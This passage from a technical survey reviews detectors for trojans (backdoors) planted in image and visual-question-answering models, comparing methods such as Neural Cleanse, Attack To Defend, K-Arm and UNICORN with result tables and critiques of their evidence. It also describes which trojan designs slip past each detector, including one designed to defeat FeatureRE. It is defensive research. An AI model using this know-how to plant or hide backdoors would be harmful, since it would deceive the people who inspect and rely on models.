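If the median of v over the images is above a threshold, the detector reports a trojan with target k. The similarities were close to 1 for the target class of a trojaned model and spread around 0 for other classes and for clean models.

These results do not prove that both attacks take the trojan's path. The attack on a single image always ends in class k. If the universal pattern also sends the images to k, the activations may be similar just because the model puts both altered versions of an image in the same class, a problem that also affected the neuron comparison by Fares and Nandakumar. The test could still work, because an untargeted search that keeps ending in k is itself a sign of a trojan.

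Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on 85 trojaned and 85 clean models with three architectures, trained on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs or a nine-class selection of ImageNet photographs. It needed only two to five clean images per class and reached AUCs of 0.99 to 1. The number of models it classified correctly depended much more on the decision rule:

| Detector and rule | Clean models correct | Trojaned models correct |
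|---|---|---|
| TrojanNet Detector, threshold of 0.7 | 84 of 85 | 82 of 85 |
| TrojanNet Detector, MAD rule | 67 of 85 | 74 of 85 |
| Neural Cleanse, MAD rule | 54 of 85 | 48 of 85 |

The threshold of 0.7 gives excellent results, but an inspector with only one model cannot know that 0.7 is a good choice. The MAD rule needs no other models because it compares the similarities across classes. With this rule, the detector still did better than Neural Cleanse, but it wrongly flagged 18 of the 85 clean models. This result is a fairer guide to what a buyer could expect, since a detector can have a near-perfect AUC even when a good threshold is hard to choose.

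In the longer version of the paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that one clean image per class was enough to reach an AUC of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 models. Weaker trojans were harder to find. When they poisoned only 0.5% of the training data, the trigger worked 30% of the time and the AUC fell to 0.82. At 1% poisoning, the trigger worked 82% of the time and the AUC was 0.95.

### Searching without clean images

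Wang, Zhang and colleagues also built a data-free version for inspectors who have no clean images. It takes any picture, even random noise, and looks for a mask and pattern that strongly activate the neurons in the layer before the classification stage. If r_i is the activation of neuron i, the search maximises

Σ w_i·r_i − λ·|m|

The optimiser chooses the weights w_i, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, along with the pattern. For a fixed picture, the best choice is to put all the weight on the most active neuron, so the search tends to concentrate on the few neurons it can excite most. Wang, Zhang and colleagues expect these to be the neurons that respond to the trigger.

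The detector then measures how much the score of each class has risen, averaged over many starting pictures:

L_k = average of [z_k(after) − z_k(before)]

A large L_k suggests that class k is the target. In one trojaned model, the target class's score rose by at least 600, while no score in a clean model rose by more than 10. The patterns from trojaned models often resembled the trigger, though sometimes in a different colour or position, while those from clean models looked like noise.

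The data-free version had an AUC of 0.99, but this was measured on only ten trojaned and ten clean models. On trojans that worked 30% of the time, its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.82 for the version that uses clean images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested the data-free version on 40 models, 20 of which had clean-label trojans, and its AUC was 0.92.

This search relies on a related assumption, that the trojan has created neurons which a small pattern can excite far more than any in a clean model. It does not try to cause a wrong answer, so it does not measure how easy the model is to fool in the same sense as the other detectors.

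### Choosing where the search starts

In all these searches, the pattern that the optimiser finds depends partly on where it starts, because the loss of a deep network has many local minima, points where no small step improves the result. A search that starts from random values may end at a pattern that resembles the ordinary features of a class and miss a much smaller one that uses the trojan. The pattern found for the target class then has a high norm, and the model passes as clean.

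Universal Soldier tries to solve this by starting closer to the shortcut. Xu and colleagues first compute a targeted universal perturbation for each class, which pushes images from all the other classes towards it. They then use this perturbation as the starting point for trigger inversion, with a mask and pattern as in Neural Cleanse. Leaving aside the weights on the terms, the second stage minimises

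ℓ(f(x′), t) − SSIM(x, x′) + |m|

SSIM, the structural similarity index, measures how alike two images look by comparing their brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, and equals 1 when the images are identical. Subtracting it favours triggers that change the picture's appearance only slightly, and the last term favours small masks. A class whose final norm is far below those of the other classes is the suspected target.

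Xu and colleagues ran experiments on 345 models and report in their conclusion that the method detected 157 of 160 trojaned models, or 98%. That count matches their tables only if 15 models with a "latent backdoor" are left out. An attacker plants this kind of trojan in a general-purpose model, and it becomes active after somebody adapts the model to a new task. Their results on German traffic signs, which are in an appendix, were weaker.

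The method only partly answers the objection by Sikka and colleagues that universal attacks may miss the shortcut. If the first perturbation is near the trojan's route, the second stage can remove the unneeded parts and reveal how small the trigger is. Otherwise, the second stage starts in the wrong place, as a random start might. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later detector with the same first author, uses adversarial noise on the neurons instead of searching over pixels.

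### Testing an input instead of the model

A universal perturbation can also help to screen inputs after the model is in use. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, compute one perturbation η from 300 clean images, keeping its L∞ norm as small as possible. They add it to each incoming image d and flag the image if

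f(d + η) = f(d)

The perturbation should change the model's answer on a clean image but not on an image with a trigger, because the trigger should override the perturbation. STRIP relies on the same idea but needs many predictions per input, while this method needs only two.

| Dataset | Classes | Triggered images caught | Clean images passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 99.63% | 90.66% |
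| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.76% | 89.82% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 99.91% | 98.85% |

Xue and colleagues attribute the high detection rates to building the perturbation from clean images only, so it disturbs a picture's main content but hardly affects the trigger. Perturbations made separately for each input did worse, with a detection rate as low as 65% for DeepFool. When an input carries a trigger, the model assigns it to the target class, so a perturbation made to change that result tends to disrupt the trigger itself. The label then changes and the image passes as clean.

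The rates for clean images suggest another explanation. About a tenth of the clean images failed the test on the two datasets with ten classes, and about a hundredth failed on the one with 43. This is roughly what would happen if the universal perturbation acted like the trigger and sent nearly every image to the target class. Triggered images would keep their label because the model already puts them in that class. Clean images that really belong to the target class would also keep their label, and they make up a tenth of a balanced ten-class dataset. Checking which classes the wrongly flagged images came from would show whether this explanation is right. If they came mostly from the target class, the test would be further evidence that universal attacks can find a trojan's shortcut.

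In either case, false alarms would be a problem in use. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images sent to the CIFAR-10 model carry a trigger. The test would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 1,000 clean images. Xue and colleagues also treat the whole model as trojaned if an image keeps its label. That rule would flag almost any model, because a universal perturbation rarely fools a model on every clean image. An inspector would have to check how many images keep their labels and whether those labels are concentrated in one class.

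## Can the test be run with queries alone?

An inspector with only black-box access to a model cannot compute the gradients that Neural Cleanse, Cassandra and Universal Soldier need. The inspector can instead build the attack on a different model and try it on the suspect one, or estimate the suspect model's gradients from its outputs.

### Attacking a stand-in model

Attack To Defend, the detector by Fares and Nandakumar, builds the attack on a reference model that the inspector trains. It relies on the fact that perturbations made to fool one model often fool other models trained for the same task. The procedure has three steps:

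1. Train the reference model on a small set of clean, labelled images. Fares and Nandakumar used 2% of the original training data, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10.
2. Attack the reference model with PGD, raising the L∞ limit ε until the model gets almost every attacked image wrong.
3. Send the clean images and the attacked ones to the suspect model, and measure its accuracy on each.

The score is the share of its accuracy that the suspect model loses:

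S = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

Suppose a model classifies 92% of the clean images correctly but only 30% of the attacked ones. Its score is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, 0.62/0.92, or 0.67. A model that falls from 92% to 50% scores 0.46. Fares and Nandakumar found that a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 worked on all their datasets. A threshold of 0.65 would flag the first model and pass the second.

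The test needs only the labels that the suspect model returns. About 100 attacked images are enough for a reliable result, so an inspector needs roughly 200 queries. According to *Supplementary Material for Attack To Defend* (2024), preparing the reference model and the attack took about 13 minutes, and testing each suspect model took a few seconds.

Fares and Nandakumar trained 50 clean models for each of three datasets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs). They compared these with trojaned models, 50 for each of two simple attacks (patches and blends) and 20 for each more elaborate attack. The table gives the percentage of models classified correctly on CIFAR-10 and then on traffic signs. Guessing would give 50%. The FeatureRE detector looks for a trigger's effect on the network's internal features.

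| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | Cassandra | Attack To Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 74 / 93 | 88 / 90 | 91 / 99 | 93 / 96.8 |
| Blend | 66 / 95 | 90 / 90 | 85 / 97 | 86.6 / 97.4 |
| Warping | 70 / 75 | 75 / 86 | 57.5 / 92.5 | 100 / 100 |
| Sample-specific, visible | 70 / 67.5 | 80 / 65 | 62 / 50 | 95 / 100 |
| Sample-specific, near-invisible | 50 / 95 | 60 / 100 | 55 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
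| Clean-label, altered images | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 85 / 50 | 95 / 95 |
| Clean-label, faint stripes | 90 / 55 | 55 / 50 | 60 / 50 | 100 / 95.5 |

The three older detectors do fairly well on patches and blends, but often do no better than chance on warped, sample-specific and clean-label triggers. Most of the 50% scores mean that the detector labelled every trojaned model clean. Attack To Defend never scores below 86%. It also works on models with only two classes, where Neural Cleanse has nothing to compare a suspicious class with. On chest X-rays labelled as normal or tuberculosis, it classified between 80% and 100% of models correctly, depending on the trigger.

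### Problems with the evidence

These are the best published results for a detector of this kind, but there are several reasons to doubt that a buyer would achieve them.

Fares and Nandakumar chose the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms, apparently on the same models they then used to measure accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the detector wrongly flagged 6.8% of clean models in the tests with patches and blends, and none in the tests with the other five attacks. A clean model contains no trojan, so its score cannot depend on which attack is being tested. Either the threshold or the set of clean models must therefore have changed between tests. An inspector doesn't know which attack to expect and has to use one threshold for all of them.

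Some of the AUCs are also too low to be consistent with the detection rates reported with them. If one threshold catches every trojaned model and flags no clean one, then every trojaned model scores higher than every clean one, and the AUC must be 1. For visible sample-specific triggers on handwritten digits, Fares and Nandakumar report 100% detection with no false alarms, but an AUC of 0.963. For the same kind of trigger on CIFAR-10, they report 90% detection with no false alarms. That requires an AUC of at least 0.90, but they report 0.862.

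Averaging the figures over five runs cannot explain the mismatch, because detection can average 100% and false alarms zero only if every run had those same rates. The supplement contains no explanation. The threshold may have varied between runs while the AUC came from the pooled scores. If so, the AUC is the better guide to how the detector would perform with a fixed threshold.

The comparison may also reflect differences unrelated to trojans. Fares and Nandakumar used a separate software package, BackdoorBench, to train the models with clean-label and near-invisible triggers. On CIFAR-10, the models with near-invisible triggers were 92.9% accurate on clean images, against 81% to 85% for those with other triggers. If the clean models came from different training code than the trojaned ones, a detector could separate clean from trojaned models by how they were trained.

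The older detectors may also have been at a disadvantage, because Fares and Nandakumar used the same settings for them on every dataset. Neural Cleanse classified only 74% of models correctly in their CIFAR-10 test with patches, compared with 95% in another group's test of the same kind.

### What does the score measure?

Attack To Defend uses large perturbations. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the reference model failed almost completely only when ε reached 0.9. The usual limit in attack research is 8/255, or about 0.03, and a change of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any picture plain grey. PGD does not have to change pixels by the full ε, and the clean models still classified a good share of the attacked images correctly, so the images must have kept some recognisable content. Even so, the score partly reflects how well a model classifies badly distorted pictures.

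The detector also worked with smaller perturbations, but less accurately. On traffic signs, it classified 96.5% of models correctly with a perturbation limit of 0.4 and about 85% with a limit of 0.006, which was enough to make the reference model lose 80% of its accuracy.

It is unclear why the attack should involve the trojan, since PGD builds the perturbations on a clean reference model, which has no shortcut for it to find. Fares and Nandakumar offer a neuron-overlap experiment as an explanation, but they attacked the trojaned models directly, so the experiment does not cover perturbations transferred from another model.

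The supplement describes a version for inspectors who have the weights. It attacks the suspect model itself and averages S over values of ε from 0 to 1. An attack that follows the suspect model's gradients has a better chance of finding the shortcut, yet this version was slightly less accurate. Averaged over the seven attacks, it scored 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on traffic signs, against 95.7% and 97.8% for the version that uses only queries. The comparison is not exact, because the two versions set their thresholds differently, but it suggests that Attack To Defend detects a general fragility in trojaned models more than it detects the shortcut. That would explain why the form of the trigger matters so little, but it would also mean the detector could wrongly flag a clean model that is fragile for some other reason.

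The results also depend on where the inspector's clean images come from. When they came from the test data instead of the training data, accuracy fell from 93% to 85% for patches on CIFAR-10 and from 95% to 80% for one of the clean-label attacks on traffic signs. A buyer will rarely have part of the seller's training data, so the lower figures are more realistic.

Switching the reference model among three convolutional architectures made little difference. The evidence on vision transformers is limited to ten clean models and ten trojaned with blended triggers, all trained on ImageNet. The trojaned models all scored above 0.7, and the clean ones scored much lower.

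### Estimating gradients from labels

*AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) tests the suspect model directly, using only the labels it returns. For each class t, it searches for a perturbation μ with a small L1 norm that makes the model classify an image as t. It then checks whether μ is concentrated on a few pixels, as it would be if it relied on a small patch trigger.

To estimate a gradient, the detector first mixes the image with one from class t until the result lies close to the boundary between t and the other classes. It then adds many small random patterns u₁, …, u_N and records an answer s for each, +1 if the model says t and −1 if it does not. The estimate is

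g = (1/N) Σ sᵢ·uᵢ

Patterns that push the image towards t count positively and the others negatively, so the average points roughly in the direction that makes t more likely. Far from the boundary, the model would give the same answer for every pattern, and the average would be close to zero.

Guo and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, the share of μ outside the trigger's pixels shrinks to zero as the number of poisoned training images grows without limit. In that limit, the model's weights outside the trigger also shrink to zero, so it could no longer perform its ordinary task. A real trojaned model still relies on the rest of the picture, so the proof is less reassuring than it sounds.

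Their experiments give better support. They divided each perturbation by its L1 norm and took the largest value, which they call the adversarial peak. In a CIFAR-10 model with a 4-by-4 patch trigger, peaks for the target class were often far higher than those for other classes, but 47% of the target-class peaks fell within the normal range, so one image is not enough. If the peaks are independent, the chance that six images all give a normal peak is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. The detector therefore takes the highest peak among 40 images from each of the other classes and adds these maxima to get a score for t. It flags a class if the MAD rule gives it an anomaly index above 4, a threshold Guo and colleagues chose using a separate set of models.

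The detector gave up little by working without the weights. These are the AUCs for models with patch triggers:

| Dataset | AEVA | Neural Cleanse | TrojanNet Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.988 | 0.956 | 0.999 |

The test needs many queries. Guo and colleagues used 200 for each gradient estimate. At that rate, one estimate for every image and target class takes 10 × 9 × 40 × 200 = 720,000 queries on a ten-class model and about 318 million on a 200-class model. They found that images from eight of the 200 classes were usually enough, which reduces the 318 million to about 13 million.

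AEVA also depends on the trigger being small. On Tiny ImageNet, it stopped working once the patch reached about 14 by 14 pixels, or 5% of the picture. Its accuracy was only 48% when three different patches led to the same target class, because the perturbation was then spread over several places. Summing the five largest values instead of using only the largest raised the accuracy to 88%.

Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, later found that AEVA did little better than chance on warped triggers. The warp shifts every image in the same way, but the resulting changes in pixel values depend on the image, so adding a fixed pattern to the pixels cannot reproduce it. Their detector searches separately for each kind of trigger the inspector can describe, such as patches, blends or warps. It makes random changes to a candidate trigger and usually keeps the ones that raise its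 success rate. This requires the model to return probabilities, because a small improvement to the trigger rarely changes a label.

On CIFAR-10 models with warped triggers, the search found triggers with an average success rate of 99.9%, against 28.8% on clean models. The inspector had to know the general formula for the warp, but not its settings. A fixed threshold was less dependable than one might expect from the AUCs of 1. For triggers made of faint, learned noise, the average success rate on trojaned CIFAR-10 models was 75%, far above the 16% on clean models but below the 95% that Popovic and colleagues use as their standard threshold.

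Queries can also be used for tests that do not measure susceptibility. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shrinks pictures from an unrelated dataset and learns a border around them that makes the suspect model classify them correctly. Trojaned models adapt to this new task less well than clean ones. The average AUC over eight attacks was 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on traffic signs. However, the inspector has to train about 20 small models for comparison, and the method works poorly on all-to-all trojans.

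### How much can queries reveal?

The detectors above use from a few hundred to many millions of queries. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, ask how many queries an inspector needs to find a working trigger. They assume that the inspector already knows the target class, a list of candidate triggers and every model the suspect might be. They count only queries and allow unlimited computation.

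Hwang and Seok construct a set of H possible models, with exactly one trigger on the list working on each. If the inspector learns only whether the model chose the target class, each failed trigger rules out one model, so the inspector may need H − 1 queries. Hwang and Seok prove that no strategy can guarantee success with fewer.

If the model returns its full label, wrong answers can also help narrow down the candidate models. Hwang and Seok built two families of models to show how much they help. In the first, a failed trigger produces one wrong label on half of the main group of models and a different wrong label on the other half, so each query can halve the number of candidates. In the second, a failed trigger may rule out only one model.

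| Possible models (H) | First family | Second family | Target class or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| Formula | log₂(2H/3) | H/3 − 1 | H − 1 |

Yet every trigger has the same success rate on corresponding models in the two families, and each query produces each label equally often across the possible models. An inspector therefore cannot use trigger success rates or label frequencies to predict how many queries are needed. Hwang and Seok trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that behave exactly as the construction requires, so real networks can have this property, though nobody has shown that ordinary trojans do.

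The theorem is about finding a trigger, which is harder than detecting a trojan. Every model in both families is trojaned, so an inspector could correctly label any of them without making a query. But if the suspects also included a clean model, on which none of the triggers works, an inspector who could see only whether each trigger succeeded would have to try all H triggers before declaring that model clean.

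Searches succeed in practice because most trojans also respond to imperfect copies of the trigger, so the inspector can tell when a candidate is getting closer. In a separate experiment, Hwang and Seok searched for triggers made of white pixels in an 8-by-8 square, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns. Their 32,768 queries were enough to test 341 patterns. With full labels, the search found a working trigger in 89% of trials on models with an ordinary patch trojan and in 7.5% of trials on models trained with GRASP, an attack that makes triggers harder to find by following gradients.

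A third group of models had learned to ignore copies of the trigger with one pixel missing, and the search failed on these models in all 120 trials. Hwang and Seok tried only one search method and developed it on the same models, so a better one might succeed. Attack To Defend does not look for a trigger, and it is unknown whether it would flag these models.

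## What must be true of the trojan for the test to work?

Searching for a trigger requires assumptions about what triggers are like, and a detector can miss any trojan that doesn't fit them. The table lists six assumptions behind the detectors described so far, each with a step that depends on it and a trojan that violates it.

| Assumption | Step that depends on it | Trojan that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
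| The trigger is small in the chosen norm | Neural Cleanse looks for a class with an unusually small mask | A large patch |
| One trigger works on images of every class | Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that moves images from all the other classes | A source-specific trojan |
| Few classes are targets | The MAD rule compares each class with the model's other classes | An all-to-all trojan |
| The trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels | The mask-and-pattern formula puts the same pattern on every image | A filter, a warp or a sample-specific trigger |
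| The trigger works nearly every time | Neural Cleanse requires a pattern that works on more than 99% of images | A trojan with a low ASR |
| The trojan resembles those in the training models | Cassandra's classifier learns from labelled models | A new kind of trigger |

Attack To Defend avoids most of these assumptions because it doesn't look for a trigger. It assumes instead that trojaned models are generally more fragile than clean ones.

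### How large can the trigger be?

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models whose triggers were white squares of increasing size. The patterns it found grew with the square. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the norm of the target class's pattern no longer stood out and the model passed. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for the YouTube faces.

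The limit on trigger size depends on how hard it is to move images into the clean classes. Wang and colleagues reason that moving every image into one class takes a larger pattern when there are more classes, so a large trigger can still look small by comparison. The limit also depends on the detector. AEVA failed on patches covering 5% of the image, even though the models had 200 classes.

Wang and colleagues add that people notice large triggers more easily. That helps only if somebody looks at the inputs, and it isn't true of filters and warps, which change almost every pixel but can leave the picture looking ordinary.

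Neural Cleanse fixes the share of images that a pattern must fool and measures the pattern's size. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) instead measures the largest share that a pattern can fool, and assumes nothing about the trigger's shape or position, or about the number of source classes. But a pattern that covers the whole picture can produce any class, so this kind of test still has to limit the pattern's size.

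### Does the trigger work on every class?

A trigger that works only on stop signs cannot make the model classify images from all the other classes as the target. Neural Cleanse then has to find some other pattern, which will usually be larger. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target classes separately. This worked in the only case they tried, a digit recognition model with one source class.

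The number of pairs grows from 90 in a ten-class model to about 1.6 million in the YouTube model with 1,283 classes. Each search took 14.6 seconds on that model, so checking every pair would take about nine months.

*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Its K-Arm detector first runs a short search on every class and every pair, then works on one candidate at a time. It chooses the candidate with the best score 70% of the time, based on how fast the candidate's trigger is shrinking and how small it already is. Otherwise it chooses at random, so that a true target with a poor early score can still be searched further.

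Shen and colleagues added two steps:

- **Pre-screening** drops a pair unless the target's score is in the top quarter of all classes on at least 90% of the source class's clean images. They expect a real target to pass because the trojan's training data links features of the source class to the target label.
- **The symmetry check** compares the trigger from class A to class B with the one from B to A. Two similar road signs are easy to confuse in both directions, but a trojan should make only one direction easy.

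The table shows the AUC and average time per model on the released models from TrojAI's Rounds 2 to 4, except those with filter triggers. Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model.

| Version of K-Arm | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.77 (1,957 s) | 0.80 (1,740 s) | 0.81 (1,624 s) |
| With pre-screening | 0.76 (141 s) | 0.80 (166 s) | 0.79 (111 s) |
| With pre-screening and symmetry | 0.89 (341 s) | 0.91 (291 s) | 0.89 (204 s) |

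Pre-screening made K-Arm at least ten times faster and hardly changed its AUC. The symmetry check then raised the AUC by 0.10 to 0.13. This gain counts against Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis that a trojan makes it easier to move images both into and out of the target class. If that were generally true, the check would have made K-Arm miss many real trojans.

K-Arm no longer needs the trigger to work on every class. Instead, it assumes that the target class scores highly on clean images and that classes which are naturally confused are confused in both directions. It still needs a small trigger, because it flags a TrojAI model if the smallest mask has a norm below 300. Shen and colleagues tested this threshold on 40 labelled models. They say filter triggers are outside K-Arm's scope, although its AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 on the hidden models of all four rounds, some of which had filter triggers.

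### How many classes can be targets?

The MAD rule works only if most classes are clean. Suppose four of a model's ten classes are targets with norms of 20, 22, 25 and 28, and the others have norms of 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 97.5 and the MAD is 15, so the smallest norm has an anomaly index of about 3.5 and the rule flags it. If the class with a norm of 95 also becomes a target and its norm drops to 30, the median falls to 65 and the MAD rises to 40. The smallest norm then has an index of about 0.8, so the model passes even though half its classes are much easier to reach than the rest.

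The test can fail sooner on real models because their norms are more spread out. Wang and colleagues could detect up to 3 target classes out of 10 in digit models, 8 of 43 in traffic-sign models, 24 of 65 in PubFig models and 375 of 1,283 in YouTube models. In the traffic-sign models, every target class still had a smaller norm than every clean class, so the search had worked and only the comparison had failed.

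Several triggers for the same target cause less trouble for Neural Cleanse, because finding one is enough to flag the class. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions as triggers. One run found only one, and it took three rounds of finding and removing triggers to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%. Other detectors, such as AEVA, work less well in this case, and Reese and colleagues list multiple triggers for one target among the weaknesses of trigger inversion.

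The MAD rule cannot work with two classes. Both norms are equally far from their median, so the MAD equals that distance, and each class always has an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) solved this problem by testing each class separately. For each clean image in a class, the detector finds the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, then tries it on the other images in the class. It repeats the search from new starting points until it finds no more images whose answers change. The expected transferability (ET) is the average share of other images whose answers change. In a clean model, a perturbation made for one image should rarely work on another. In a trojaned model, the smallest perturbation for many images should be close to the trigger, which works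 on nearly all of them.

If the ET of one class is above ½, the detector reports the other class as a target. The threshold comes from considering two random images of the same class. Let P₂ be the probability that each image's perturbation works on the other image, and P₀ the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases only one perturbation works, and it is equally likely to be either one. This gives

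ET = P₂ + ½(1 − P₂ − P₀) = ½ + ½(P₂ − P₀)

If P₂ is 0.1 and P₀ is 0.7, the ET is 0.2. If the two values are swapped, it is 0.8.

The formula is true of any model, so it doesn't show that ½ separates clean models from trojaned ones. That also requires P₀ to be larger than P₂ in clean models. Xiang and colleagues support this with experiments and with a proof for a simplified linear classifier.

Xiang and colleagues tested the threshold on two-class models built from six image datasets, counting a trojaned model as caught only if the detector found every target class. A search for added patterns caught 136 of 145 trojaned models and flagged none of 145 clean ones. A search for patches caught 103 of 105 trojaned models but also flagged 14 of the clean ones. They matched the search to the kind of trigger, but an inspector who doesn't know the kind would have to run both searches and accept the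 false alarms from both.

Expected transferability doesn't need many clean classes, and its threshold is set without labelled models. However, it works only if single-image attacks find the trojan, and Sikka and colleagues doubt that they do so reliably. The trigger therefore has to be about as small as the perturbations that would fool the model anyway.

For models with more than two classes, Xiang and colleagues pool the images from every class except the suspected target. This separated nine trojaned models, whose highest ETs ranged from 0.65 to 0.99, from three clean ones, whose highest ETs were at most 0.27. A source-specific trojan would be much harder to detect this way. If the trigger works on only one of nine pooled classes, both images in a random pair come from that class about once in 81 pairs, so the trojan hardly raises the ET.

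### Is the trigger a fixed pattern of pixels?

A single mask and pattern generally cannot reproduce a filter or a warp. Wang, Mei and colleagues looked instead for something that different triggers have in common inside the network (*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, 2022). They examined the last convolutional layer of models with six kinds of trojan. In each model, a small group of neurons responded in nearly the same way to most triggered images, whatever else the images showed.

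Their detector, FeatureRE, searches for such a group. It trains a second network to alter clean images and also chooses a mask m over the neurons of the layer. Let a be the activations of a clean image, ā the average activations of the altered images, and g the part of the model after this layer. The search minimises

ℓ(g((1 − m)·a + m·ā), t)

FeatureRE keeps most of a clean image's activations and overwrites a few with values from the altered images. It reports a trojan if this makes the model classify more than 80% of clean images as class t. The search can alter the images only slightly. The overwritten neurons must respond almost identically to all the altered images, and they can make up at most about 5% of the layer.

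With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly on average. On CIFAR-10 models, its accuracy was 93% for filters, 93% for warps and 95% for triggers that vary with the input. K-Arm's accuracy on the same models was 50%, 73% and 55%. FeatureRE did less well in later tests by Fares and Nandakumar, where it was close to chance on clean-label trojans.

*UNICORN* keeps the mask and pattern but lets the search choose where to apply them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, write a triggered image as

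x′ = Q((1 − m)·P(x) + m·Δ)

The network P turns the image into another representation, and the network Q turns it back. The search trains both. If they leave the image unchanged, the formula is the same as the one from Neural Cleanse. For a filter, P might learn a representation in which the filter makes the same change to every picture.

The table shows the percentage of models that each detector classified correctly. Each figure comes from 20 trojaned and 20 clean models with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10.

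| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Instagram filter | 52.5 | 50 | 97.5 |
| Warp | 67.5 | 72.5 | 92.5 |

Both new detectors make an assumption about activations instead of pixels. UNICORN looks for triggers whose effect on a few neurons determines the class, regardless of what the other neurons do. When Wang, Mei and colleagues removed this condition, the average success rate of the triggers UNICORN found fell from 94% to about 65%. The search therefore depends heavily on the trojan behaving this way.

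Both detectors still assume that the trigger leaves the picture looking much the same and is small in some sense. UNICORN limits its mask to about 10% of the learned representation. Reese and colleagues likewise say that trigger inversion assumes a consistent trigger that is small in the feature space. An attacker who knows the test can design a trojan to pass it. When Wang, Mei and colleagues tried this, FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%.

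### Triggers split between a picture and a question

A trigger can also be split between two kinds of input. Visual question answering models receive a picture and a question about it. A dual-key trojan in such a model works only when the picture contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word, so a search for either half alone is likely to fail. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) searched for both together and reached an AUC of 0.92 on these trojans, compared with 0.6 for detectors that search only one kind of input.

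Searching over pixels didn't work, because an object detector processes the picture first and passes only selected regions to the rest of the model. Those regions may not include a random patch, in which case the optimiser gets no useful gradient. TIJO avoids this by adding the same pattern to the object detector's output for every region.

Words need a different method because they cannot change gradually. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. If e₀ is the embedding of the current trigger word, TIJO looks for a word whose embedding e minimises

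(e − e₀)·∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the new word replaced the current one. TIJO alternates between improving the word and improving the picture pattern, and repeats the search for every possible answer. A classifier trained on labelled models then uses the lowest loss and the trigger's success rate to judge the model.

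TIJO can find a trigger split between inputs, but it adds two requirements. The object detector must be clean, because the search bypasses it, and the inspector needs reference models. Sur and colleagues had 320 labelled models for training on dual-key trojans.

### Does the trigger have to work every time?

Neural Cleanse and K-Arm require a pattern that works on at least 99% of images, while UNICORN requires 90% and FeatureRE 80%. If the attacker's trigger works less often than the detector requires, the search has to add other changes to fool the model on the remaining images, which makes the pattern larger. Wang and colleagues report that their results were not sensitive to the 99% threshold, but every trigger in their main tests worked at least 97% of the time.

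Expected transferability (ET) also needs a fairly reliable trigger. Suppose the trigger works on a share p of the images and no other perturbation carries over from one image to another. A perturbation then carries over only if the trigger works on both images, which has probability p². ET therefore exceeds ½ only if p is above 0.71. A trigger that works on 60% of images gives an ET of 0.36, so the test judges the model clean.

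There is little evidence about weaker trojans because researchers often leave them out of their tests. The triggers in UNICORN's tests all worked more than 95% of the time. For a round of language models in 2024, the TrojAI team accepted a trojaned model only if every trigger in it had an ASR above 95%. The tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues are an exception, and their detector did worse on the weaker trojans. High detection rates on benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a detector would find trojans that work only some of the time.

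A reliable trigger can cause similar trouble if the search cannot reproduce it closely. Some trojans in object-detection models respond only to the exact patch. Reese and colleagues describe ODSCAN, a detector that a team at Purdue University built for such models. The patterns it found often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Patches can also fool clean object-detection models more than 50% of the time, so lowering the detection threshold would cause false alarms.

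ODSCAN deals with this by searching only for polygon-shaped patches and considering the model's confidence in the objects it detects. Its AUC was 0.95 in one TrojAI round and 0.93 in another. It can accept a less reliable pattern because it assumes more about the trigger's shape.

### Does the trojan resemble the ones used in training?

Trained detectors such as Cassandra learn from labelled models, so they may miss a trojan unlike those in their training data. ULP, an earlier trained detector, learns a set of input patterns that make clean and trojaned models give different outputs. Shen and colleagues trained it on 500 models from Round 1 of TrojAI, but its AUC on the hidden models from the same round was only 0.59. They suspect that ULP overfitted, because the models had different sets of classes and their triggers had little in common.

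In the tests by Wang, Mei and colleagues, ULP detected only one of 20 models with warped triggers. Another trained detector classified 80% of models correctly, compared with 95% for FeatureRE. Both groups were comparing ULP with their own detectors, so they had less reason to make it perform well. But Cassandra's designers also found that Cassandra did worse on unfamiliar architectures.

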